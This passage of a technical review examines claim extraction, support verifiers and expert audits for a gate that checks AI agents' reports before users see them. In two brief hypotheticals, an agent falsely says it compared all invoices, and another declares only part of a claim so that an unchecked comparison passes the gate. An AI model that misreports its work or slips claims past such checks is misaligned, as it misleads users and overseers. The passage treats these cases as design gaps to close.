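VERISCORE's claims are nearly all faithful to the text, but they miss 44% of the verifiable information. Human raters had strongly preferred its claim lists to SAFE's, perhaps because a pointless claim on a list is easier to notice than a missing one. A gate needs almost all of a text's claims, whereas a tool that scores the text can work from a sample. SAFE and DnD cover much more, but they also turn most of the unverifiable material into claims. A gate using either would search for evidence to support opinions and then block them.

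Coverage also limits how many errors a gate can catch. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of the unsupported claims it receives, and the extractor skips supported and unsupported statements equally often. The gate then catches 79% of the unsupported statements in the text with Claimify's coverage (0.876 × 0.9), and 50% with VERISCORE's.

Claimify leads by only about two points in the context test, and with Bing instead of Google its advantage over VERISCORE was not statistically significant. For a gate, the failures matter more than this lead. With Google, 6.5% of Claimify's claims passed although the version with full context failed, which could let an error through. Another 5.0% failed although the full version passed, which could cause a false block. A further 7.9% passed on evidence that did not support the full version. Some of these differences may come from the search engine, because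 the two versions of a claim produce different queries.

The coverage figures probably overstate Claimify's performance slightly. They exclude sentences that Claimify set aside as ambiguous, along with fragments, questions and reference lists, leaving 5,900 of the 6,490 sentences. Of those, they use only the 81% where GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on whether the sentence contained anything verifiable. GPT-4o also graded the coverage. When Metropolitansky and Larson checked 806 of its coverage labels by hand, they disagreed with only 25, but 24 of those counted missing information as covered.

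Smaller manual checks of other extractors also found few unfaithful claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. One misstated the answer it came from, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, examined 120 passages from AI answers to veterinary questions and found problems with the extracted claims in 11 of them. In five passages the extractor had slightly changed the meaning, in three it had not fully split the text, in two it had left a reference unresolved, and in one it had produced uninformative claims. They found no invented claims and no omissions. When they corrected the faulty claim lists by hand and rescored the passages, the scores of the affected passages changed by an average of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale.

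VETSCORE is a scoring tool that weights each claim by the harm it could do if wrong. The five claims whose meaning changed during extraction shift its score only slightly, but such changes would be more serious in a gate that blocks unsupported claims. If extraction changes the dose in a claim about a drug, the verifier may approve a dose that the answer does not give.

### Text that yields no claim

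By default, text reaches the reader unchecked if the extractor finds no claim in it. Suppose the agent reviewing Harlow Freight had written, "Having compared all 14 invoices with the price list, I found that invoice 212 exceeds the agreed price." An extractor that keeps only the main clause would produce a supported claim about invoice 212, so the whole sentence would pass, including the false statement that the agent had compared all 14 invoices.

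Entire sentences can escape in the same way. In the Copilot test, 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. Applying the measured error rates to 1,000 such sentences gives these figures:

| Per 1,000 sentences | Claimify | VERISCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a factual claim | 630 | 630 |
| Contain a factual claim but yield none | 38 | 203 |
| Contain no factual claim and yield none | 327 | 362 |

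If a checker passed every sentence that yields no claim, 38 factual sentences would go through unchecked with Claimify, and 203 with VERISCORE. Blocking all such sentences would stop the factual ones, but with Claimify it would also delete 327 sentences of introduction, opinion and advice, so someone who asked an agent for a recommendation would not get it. Flagging them would avoid both problems in principle, but it would put a warning on more than a third of the text, and readers might soon ignore the warnings.

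Running a more inclusive extractor on the leftover sentences would not narrow them down much. SAFE misses almost no factual sentences, but it extracts claims from 93.5% of the sentences that contain none.

Checking pipelines also miss some claims in research reports. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write such reports, estimates that its pipeline covers about 91% of the verifiable claims. If a pipeline like this were used to block unsupported claims, readers would need to know which claims it had not checked.

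The ambiguous sentences should have a separate policy because the extractor has found a problem in them. Microsoft's article gives an example from a GPT-4o summary of news about emerging markets. One sentence reports a U.N. finding that contaminated water made many residents of Derna, Libya, ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether the U.N. or the writer had drawn the lesson about water management, so it set aside the whole sentence, including the checkable finding about illness. If a gate passes such sentences, unsupported claims can get through unchecked because they are written unclearly.

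Ambiguous sentences are rare enough to flag individually. About 8% of the Copilot sentences were fragments, questions and the like, and including the ambiguous sentences brought the total to 9%, so roughly 1% were ambiguous. Unlike a fact-checker of published text, a gate can also send an ambiguous sentence back to the model that wrote it for clarification, then check the new version.

If a passage has no citation, VETSCORE gives every claim in it a support score of zero without running the verifier. This suits a system in which every statement should have a citation, but it would penalise summaries and transitions in an ordinary agent's report.

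### When the model declares its own claims

A designer can avoid extraction by making the writing model list its own claims. In VERITYGATE, the gate for credit-card advice, Gupta has the model return each claim as a record. The record contains the claim's text and type, together with the evidence, names and numbers it relies on. Fixed rules then check four things:

- The cited evidence exists.
- The names are on a list of allowed names.
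- Each number exactly matches an allowed one.
- The evidence is of the kind that this type of claim requires. A claim that one card beats another on dining, for example, must cite the record that names the winner in that category.

Before any repair, these strict rules rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and just under half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. After one round of repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 1.3% of Sonnet's had no claims left. Gupta warns that these are rejection rates, not rates of false statements. All 841 of Sonnet's remaining failures broke the rule about the kind of evidence, and only one also contained a disallowed number.

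In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 such failures cited evidence, but of the wrong kind. Gupta showed three raters 25 failures of this type, and in 22 cases a majority agreed that the cited evidence did not reasonably support the claim. A claim with a wrong citation may still be right, and if another record supports it, rejecting it is a false block.

The same rules check only what the model declares. A statement outside the records never reaches the user, but a name or number in a claim's text escapes the check if the model leaves it out of the lists. In a sample of ten passing claims, Gupta found one that mentioned "general purchases", a phrase missing from the allowed names. The model had declared nothing for that claim, so the gate had nothing to check and passed it. All three raters said that the phrase was not in the evidence.

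The gate treats a missing list of claims as an empty one, and two of the six claim types have no rule about what kind of evidence they need. A claim of either type therefore passes if the model doesn't declare it. In the Harlow review, the agent could write "Harlow billed €48,200, less than any other carrier", declare only the amount, and get the comparison past the gate.

Gupta proposes checking the prose as well as the declared fields. This would close the gap, but it requires a way to find the names, numbers and statements in the prose, which brings back part of the extraction problem.

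### Whether splitting helps the verifier

Splitting a sentence into claims lets a gate remove one wrong date and keep the rest. It is less clear whether splitting also makes verdicts more accurate. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators labelled each one and marked the relevant sentences in news articles. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true.

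The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
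| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting claims clearly helped only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and the model was also given the correct verdict on every sub-claim. No working gate has those verdicts. Without them, splitting with matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting.

A more realistic test used labels predicted by Qwen on a smaller set of rumours. The score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, so predicted labels lowered the score far more when the evidence was not specific to each sub-claim. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, splitting claims with repeated evidence and no labels lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. The same method made no clear difference on a set of claims about COVID-19.

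These experiments test verdicts on whole rumours, but a gate acts on individual claims, so a lower score for splitting does not mean that a gate should stop doing it. The results do suggest that a gate should retrieve separate evidence for each claim, as Singh's gate does with five passages per claim. Using the same documents for every claim is simpler but gave the worst results.

### How finely to split

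Short claims are easier to match with evidence, but they lose context, and restoring it makes them longer again. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a biography that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. The fragment "He was a director" is true of Tarantino, but it can't be checked until "he" is identified. With context added, it becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and the verifier rejects the whole claim because the added context is false, even though Tarantino was a director.

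Their remedy, DNDSCORE, gives the verifier both versions of each claim but has it judge only the short one, using the long one as background. Wanner and colleagues then scored the same biographies, written by 12 language models, with different combinations of splitting, context and verification. The share of supported claims was 33% when a standard verifier received only the short claims, 46% when the extractor added context after splitting, and 62% when the extractor added context before splitting and DNDSCORE did the checking. Removing repeated and uninformative claims lowered the highest figure only to 59%. A gate's block rate therefore depends on how its designer combines these steps, though a higher share of supported claims is not necessarily more accurate.

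The best claim size also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims containing different numbers of facts and measured various verifiers' confidence on them. With retrieved evidence, confidence was highest on one-fact claims for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and on four-fact claims for a smaller model trained for fact-checking.

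Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further. Its reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, which needs no human labels. On text from Perplexity's AI search engine, this raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points for claims with two or four facts. On text from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy did not. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked against retrieved evidence, the trained method was right 65% of the time, while four fixed ways of splitting scored between 81% and 89%. Rewarding confidence is therefore risky, because the model can learn to produce claims that the verifier judges confidently but incorrectly.

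Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried a broader reward. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the splits of a model fifty times larger. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct formatting, for claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for claims that met a quality checklist. The table gives averages over six test settings.

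| Extractor | Claims per input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, before training | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| VERISCORE's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| The same untrained prompt on a 405-billion-parameter model | 8.7 | 70.5% |
| The trained 8-billion-parameter model | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Both extremes did badly, although Lu and colleagues' method ran with a different verifier, so its result is not exactly comparable. FActScore's prompt produced trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", each of which requires a search and gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. After training, a small model slightly outperformed a very large one, which matters for a gate that has to process every answer. The gain over VERISCORE's prompt was less than two points.

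When Magomere and colleagues left out the checklist and rewarded the untrained model only for formatting and the verifier's success, it extracted fewer, broader claims. Its macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in its training data, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on general-knowledge questions. With the full training, the scores were 73.2% and 67.2%.

The results were much weaker on long Copilot answers, which resemble an agent's report more closely than biographies do. Lu and colleagues' method recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. It still had the highest reported F1 score, 67.6%. The paper defines this score as the plain average over the two classes, but a recall of 8% on one class limits that average to about 56%, so the reported figure can't have been calculated that way. Balanced accuracy is the safer measure, and on these answers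 it ranged from 50% to 56% for every extractor, where guessing would give 50%. Each verdict on an answer combines the scores of many claims, often about 30, so verdicts on individual claims may be more accurate.

The trained extractor also depends partly on the verifier used to train it. When Magomere and colleagues paired the extractor with a different verifier, balanced accuracy fell in five of the six settings, and in two of the six an untrained model of the same size outperformed it. A designer who replaces the verifier therefore has to retest the extractor.

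## Tests of the support verdict

Suppose the termination clause in the Harlow review reads, "Either party may terminate this agreement on 60 days' written notice." The verifier has to reject the claim that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. An entailment model, a prompted language model and an exact rule would each check this claim differently.

### One claim, three verifiers

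An entailment (NLI) model scores how well the clause supports the claim, usually from 0 to 1. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) passes a claim that scores above 0.5 and treats both contradicted and unmentioned claims as unsupported. A claim checked against several passages keeps its highest score. The gate would block the erroneous Harlow claim if it scored 0.3 but pass it if it scored 0.6.

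Tang and colleagues trained their models to notice missing details. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that proved the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model with 770 million parameters came close to GPT-4 after training on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 examples from an older entailment dataset.

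The Harlow claim is still difficult, because it copies the clause and changes one number. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested three MiniCheck models and two GPT models. In summaries and long answers, these verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source. Models that read long documents in pieces can also miss the support for a claim that combines distant passages, because it may not all appear in one piece.

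A prompted language model receives the clause, the claim and instructions. Do Rosario and Atef told GPT-6 Astra to judge only from the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted or numerically wrong. Such a model would probably detect that the claim says 90 days and the clause says 60. But it might still accept the claim because 90 days' notice satisfies a 60-day minimum, although most readers would take the claim to state the required period. Examples can make the standard clearer. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 12 language models improved when nine worked examples were added to the prompt.

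An exact rule extracts 90 from the claim, finds only 60 in the clause, and blocks the claim. If the contract said "sixty", a simple rule would also block a correct claim of 60 days. With the clause as written, it would wrongly pass "Harlow must reply to complaints within 60 days", because it checks only that the number appears, not what it refers to.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* how a number rule performed inside a larger verifier that their company sells. Among the benchmark claims it decided, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, so its block precision was 21%. Despite this low precision, the rule barely affects pooled balanced accuracy, because it rejected only about 0.5% of all supported claims and caught about 0.5% of all unsupported ones.

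The costs below are for 1,000 claims. The 2024 figure comes from dividing the cost of a test on about 13,000 claims.

| Verifier | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Almost nothing | Blocks the same value in another format, passes a number attached to the wrong thing |
| Small entailment model (MiniCheck, 2024) | $0.02 | Passes near-copies with one wrong detail, blocks paraphrases |
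| Decision model without text output (Jev, 2026) | $0.05 | Passed 23% of unsupported claims, blocked 18% of supported ones |
| Prompted frontier model (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | $8.93 | Passed 14% of unsupported claims, blocked 27% of supported ones |

The false-block rates for Jev and Astra are calculated from the counts that Do Rosario and Atef report. Astra has a lower miss rate than Jev, but it costs 187 times as much and makes more false blocks.

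### Scores since 2024

Tang and colleagues released their models with LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims come from language models, and nobody planted errors in them. The first version had ten datasets, and the maintainers later added an eleventh, announced in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test set now has 29,320 claims. A model's score is its average balanced accuracy across the datasets.

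RAGTruth, the added dataset, is easier than most of the others, so the table gives the average over the original ten datasets where the published figures allow it.

| Verifier | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (best earlier specialised model) | 70.4 | – |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | – |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 76.8 | 77.4 |
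| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | – | 78.1 |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | 78.7 | 79.5 |

The figures for the larger MiniCheck come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and those for the last two systems from Hobbs and Hinson. In mid-November 2026, the five best published systems were within one point of each other. GauntletScore is effectively tied with the leader, because its 95% confidence interval is about two points wide.

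Scores on the original datasets have therefore risen by about three points since GPT-4's result in 2024, but the gains vary by dataset. On WiCE, which tests whether cited pages support sentences from Wikipedia, the score rose from 80.4 for GPT-4 to 87.1 for nimble-v4-max. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, it rose only from 59.2 to 60.4.

Small models have improved more clearly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before the verdict. The model scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, higher than the MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, but its score dropped to 57.5 without the reasoning. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it scored 64.7 and MiniCheck scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing. A good average on LLM-AggreFact therefore doesn't mean a verifier will work on a new kind of text.

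Label errors also make these scores less reliable. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%), such as a claim of "1000" where the document has "1000.3". After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place, and the score of the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose from 76 to 86.

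After the labels were corrected, the number of unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported ones rose slightly. So some of the unsupported claims that verifiers seem to miss in benchmarks are probably supported claims with wrong labels. But the corrected scores may overstate how accurate language models are. People inspected only examples where at least one of four models disagreed with the label and gave a plausible reason, so they didn't correct wrong labels that all four models agreed with.

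### What balanced accuracy hides

Unlike balanced accuracy, block precision depends on how common unsupported claims are. Hobbs and Hinson publish the counts for each dataset, so readers can calculate GauntletScore's false-block rate and block precision.

| Dataset | Unsupported claims | Balanced accuracy | False-block rate | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (steps in model reasoning) | 77% | 90.6 | 4% | 99% |
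| RAGTruth (text written from supplied documents) | 8% | 87.8 | 15% | 34% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 10% | 76.5 | 5% | 57% |
| ExpertQA | 20% | 60.0 | 40% | 27% |

Of the four, RAGTruth is probably the most like an agent's report, because models wrote its text from documents and most of the claims are supported. GauntletScore has high balanced accuracy on it, but two out of three of its blocks would be mistakes.

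One of the cheap models inside GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 87.9 on RAGTruth when used alone, almost the same as the full system. It would wrongly block about 1,130 of the 15,102 supported claims, while the full system would wrongly block about 2,280 but catch about 95 more of the 1,269 unsupported claims. The leaderboard doesn't show this difference, even though the full system would draw twice as many complaints about false blocks.

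Godbole and Jia found a similar reversal on ExpertQA. GPT-4-turbo kept 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while the larger MiniCheck had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two verifiers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. A designer who picks a verifier from the leaderboard therefore needs to remeasure its errors on text from the agent it will check.

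### Larger models and extra roles

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to improve a verifier: using a larger model, asking the same model several times, and dividing the work among several roles. The test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. To keep search out of the comparison, the researchers gave every procedure the same packet for each claim, containing the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims.

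A single judge model read the packet and answered "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". In the voting procedure, one model answered the same question five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The Tribunal, a procedure with roles, had four steps.

1. An advocate quotes passages for or against the claim, and a challenger separately looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
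2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing what the advocate or challenger took it to show.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposed one. It derives the verdict from the admitted findings and abstains if there are none.

In the table, "decided" means any verdict other than "not enough information". The wrong decisions follow from the published counts.

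| Procedure | Correct (of 300) | Supported claims recognised (of 105) | Decided | Decided wrongly | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 72 | 203 | 50 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 44 | 146 | 28 | 3,824 |
| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 44 | 159 | 38 | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 30B judge | 99 | 19 | 79 | 22 | 3,585 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 74 | 212 | 49 | 18,678 |
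| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 69 | 166 | 36 | 17,244 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 50 | 153 | 32 | 16,709 |

The larger judges were right less often because they answered "not enough information" more often. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information".

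A gate that passes only supported claims would have a false-block rate of 31% with the 9B judge and 58% with the 27B judge. But the 27B judge also made 22 fewer wrong decisions and 35 fewer correct ones, a trade-off that total accuracy does not show. The larger judge is the better choice if a wrong decision does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The experiment does not show that model size is useless in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model, compressed all the models to four bits, and switched off step-by-step reasoning. A prompt written for the 27B model might have closed the gap.

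Adding roles was no more accurate than repeating the same judge and taking a vote. The Tribunal alone did worse than the single 9B judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had gotten right. Using the judge's verdict whenever the Tribunal abstained gave 195 correct answers, compared with 196 for the vote, and used slightly more tokens. The Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's errors but overturned 7 of its correct verdicts. The combination and the vote each gained about three percentage points over the single judge, which is small compared with the 8% of claims whose correctness changed between the single judge and the vote.

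Within the Tribunal, the choice of auditor had the most effect on outcomes. Procedures with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85–95% of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Using an auditor from another model family made no clear difference to accuracy, and its errors overlapped with the judge's just as much. The program's rules could also block good evidence. For example, three figures of around 10% refuted a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. Three of the single judges marked the claim as refuted, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In one version, the auditor agreed with the refutation, but a rule blocked it because the claim didn't state the period of the comparison.

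GauntletScore also combines several models, with a similar result. Two cheap models check every claim, a frontier model is used unless both confidently find support, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination scored 80.0 and the frontier model alone scored 79.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The combination kept more supported claims than the frontier model alone but caught fewer unsupported ones. It can save some money because the two cheap models handled 20% of the full test set without the frontier model and were right on 98.7% of those claims.

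### When the evidence does not settle the claim

A third verdict, such as "not covered", separates missing evidence from contradiction, but only if the verifier returns it when evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by removing the fact-checkers' evidence and leaving only the passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still ruled for or against 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge did so for 21.

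The Tribunal with the 9B model decided 38 claims. One was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet contained an answer from another story, which named the prank website "React 365". The advocate and the challenger quoted this answer as proof that the vegan claim came from a prank, and the auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so the program's check did not stop it.

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier designed on the principle that a wrong verdict is worse than no verdict. It checks claims made in spoken conversations, such as traffic stops. For each claim, it retrieves five legal rules and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not covered. A 7-billion-parameter language model restates the claim, selects one of the rules, quotes the deciding words, and marks the claim and the rule as the same, different or unrelated.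 Fixed code turns that answer into the verdict. If the model selects no rule, the verdict is "not covered".

In a test on 141 claims about traffic law, an error counted as serious if the system called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported.

| Version | Correct | Serious errors | Answered "not covered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1% | 5 | 28% |
| No retrieved rules | 59.6% | 20 | 32% |
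| Model states the verdict itself | 78.7% | 13 | 23% |
| Ten rules instead of five | 85.1% | 10 | 18% |
| 14B model instead of 7B | 83.0% | 13 | 18% |

The model without rules abstained slightly more often than the full system but still made four times as many serious errors. Caution alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, which came from having the right text to compare. Restating the claim mainly helped with negations such as "can't" and "don't need", which the model often misread when it gave the verdict directly.

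The full system was sometimes too cautious. It answered "not covered" on 39 claims, but only 16 of them lacked a rule. In 13 of the other 23, the search had failed to find the right rule. Some of the serious errors were simple. For example, the system accepted a speed limit of 30 in a Texas alley while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. Forcha and colleagues note that comparing the two numbers would have caught this error. That is a better use of a number rule than searching a whole document for a match.

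A gate that passed only the claims CLAIMGATE marks as supported would block 8 of the 66 supported claims and pass 4 of the 75 others, for a block precision of 90%. On text where only 5% of claims are unsupported, the same error rates would give a block precision of 29%. The error rates may also be higher in practice, because the researchers wrote the test claims themselves. With the same settings, CLAIMGATE was right on 87.8% of 148 claims about allergies. It again made 5 serious errors, compared with 20 without retrieved passages.

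### Whether abstaining improves accuracy

Declining to answer helps only if the verifier declines on claims it would otherwise get wrong. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested an agent that searches the web and academic papers, runs code where useful, and may answer "uncertain". The agent gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims, and 97.8% of those verdicts were correct. Counting the six abstentions as wrong lowers its accuracy to 91.6%.

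The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and was right on 97.9%. Each system therefore gave two wrong answers, and the six abstentions did not improve accuracy. There were so few errors to avoid that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Yang reports figures for only one level of abstention.

Do Rosario and Atef kept only the verdicts in which Jev's confidence exceeded a threshold, and they raised the threshold step by step. The miss rates below cover only the claims whose verdicts they kept.

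| Claims decided | Passed claims that are supported | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 69.1% | 88.1% | 16.8% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 48.7% | 93.5% | 7.2% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

Abstaining clearly works here, but a low miss rate requires leaving about half or more of the claims undecided. Jev's confidence only moderately predicts its mistakes, and it gave ten wrong verdicts with full confidence.

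The undecided claims still need an answer, so Do Rosario and Atef simulated sending them to Astra. The combination matched Astra's balanced accuracy at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of Astra's cost, but it passed 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave about the same accuracy, so on this sample Jev's confidence helped in choosing which claims to leave undecided but not which to send to the stronger model.

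## Expert audits of blocked and passed claims

In an audit, people judge whether a system's own decisions to block or pass claims were right, whereas a benchmark tests a verifier on claims that other people chose and labelled. Three studies from 2026 include such a check, covering answers about cardiology, text written from supplied documents, and biographies and other general answers.

### Cardiology answers

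In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid ran a complete checking pipeline on 160 questions about four European guidelines. A hundred describe a patient, and the other 60 are about facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five guideline passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable.

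The pipeline blocks only refuted claims, which it sends back to GPT-5.4 for rewriting. It lets through claims that the passages do not cover. The researchers ran the pipeline three times under each of four search settings, which gave 1,920 checked answers. The settings differed in how finely they split the guidelines and in whether they searched all the guidelines or only the relevant guideline or section.

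The verifier refuted 606 claims at the first check, and the researchers compared each one with the guidelines by hand. The same claim could come up in several runs and settings, so the table also gives the number of distinct claims.

| Audit label | Blocked claims | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination (contradicts the guideline) | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error (consistent with the guideline) | 235 | 75 |
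| Conflict between sources (correct by another source, not contradicted by the guideline) | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch (follows another version of the guideline) | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

By the study's count, 47% of the blocks were correct, with a range of 45% to 51% across search settings. The best setting searched only the guideline section used to write the question, which a deployed system may be unable to identify. When each distinct claim is counted once, the share of correct blocks falls to 37%, because the verifier flagged real errors more often than sound claims. The 47% figure is the better estimate for a gate that checks each answer once.

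Block precision also depends on what the gate is meant to block. A gate that enforces the current guideline should probably block a claim that follows an outdated one. A claim supported only by some other source has no support in the evidence consulted. If both kinds of block count as correct, precision rises to 61%, and the remaining 39% of blocks are plain verifier errors.

Most of the real errors were small. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 25 gave a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only six cited a guideline for something it doesn't contain.

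### Half the blocks wrong, few sound claims blocked

An internist reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had labelled supported, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five errors. The researchers had deliberately included all 11 claims (out of 300) that a second model had disputed, and three of the five errors were among them. After correcting for this oversampling, they estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims are wrong, or about 452 claims (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

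This estimate and the 606 blocked claims together give the full table of outcomes, in which "sound" includes the version mismatches and the conflicts between sources.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 284 | about 452 | about 736 |
| Sound | 322 | about 13,822 | about 14,144 |
| Total | 606 | 14,274 | 14,880 |

The gate blocked only 2.3% of the sound claims (322 of about 14,144). But it still blocked more sound claims than wrong ones, because sound claims were about 19 times as common.

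The same imbalance explains how a gate can miss most errors and still pass text that is nearly all correct. About 5% of the claims were wrong before filtering. The verifier caught 284 of an estimated 736 wrong claims, a miss rate of about 61%. Errors still made up 3.2% of the claims that passed, so about 97% of those claims were correct, only slightly more than the 95% that would have been correct with no gate.

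These estimates are rough. Given the confidence interval for accepted claims, the miss rate could be anywhere from 25% to 77%. The internist also saw only claims labelled supported. Claims labelled unverifiable pass too, but nobody sampled them.

The study reports recall differently, as the share of the 59 known hallucinations that the verifier flagged. In a single run, it flagged 36–41% of them, depending on the search setting. Over three runs, it flagged 71–80% at least once. These percentages overstate recall across all errors because they exclude errors that no run flagged.

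The design also lowers these figures in another way. Each run started from its own initial answer, so an error that GPT-5.4 made in only one of the three answers counts as missed in the other two. The rise from about 40% with one run to 71–80% with three therefore comes partly from collecting errors across three different texts. Someone who checks a single answer three times would gain less.

### A second opinion on each verdict

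GPT-5.4 also served as a second verifier, re-judging the 606 blocked claims and 300 accepted ones with the same instructions and passages. It also marked 234 of the 284 true hallucinations as contradicting the guideline, but it repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 errors.

A gate that blocked a claim only when both models refuted it would have made 383 of the 606 blocks, and 61% of them would have been correct instead of 47%, but it would have let through another 50 real errors. Blocking a claim when either model refutes it would catch more errors but also wrongly block more claims. In the sample of 300 accepted claims, the second model refuted 11, and three of those 11 claims were wrong. At that rate, the rule would add about 520 blocks to the original 606, and roughly 140 of the added blocks would be correct. The researchers recommend sending disputed claims to a person. That seems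 sensible, since the disputed claims in the sample were wrong about 12 times as often as the other accepted claims, though 11 claims are too few for a precise ratio.

There is also some doubt about the audit because both models refuted 113 claims that the auditors defended. The internist checked the claims that the auditors had called hallucinations and reclassified three. She did not check the claims they had called verifier errors, so her review could only lower the count of correct blocks. If all 113 claims were real errors, block precision would be 66%. The researchers list these claims for re-examination.

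Her reading of the accepted claims may have missed errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts recheck 834 sections of chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, all with some sign of a possible error. In 70% of the comparisons, the first annotator had accepted a section in which the expert found an error, and the reverse happened in only 3%. The experts also disagreed with each other at times. In the 114 sections read by two experts, the two agreed 81% of the time.

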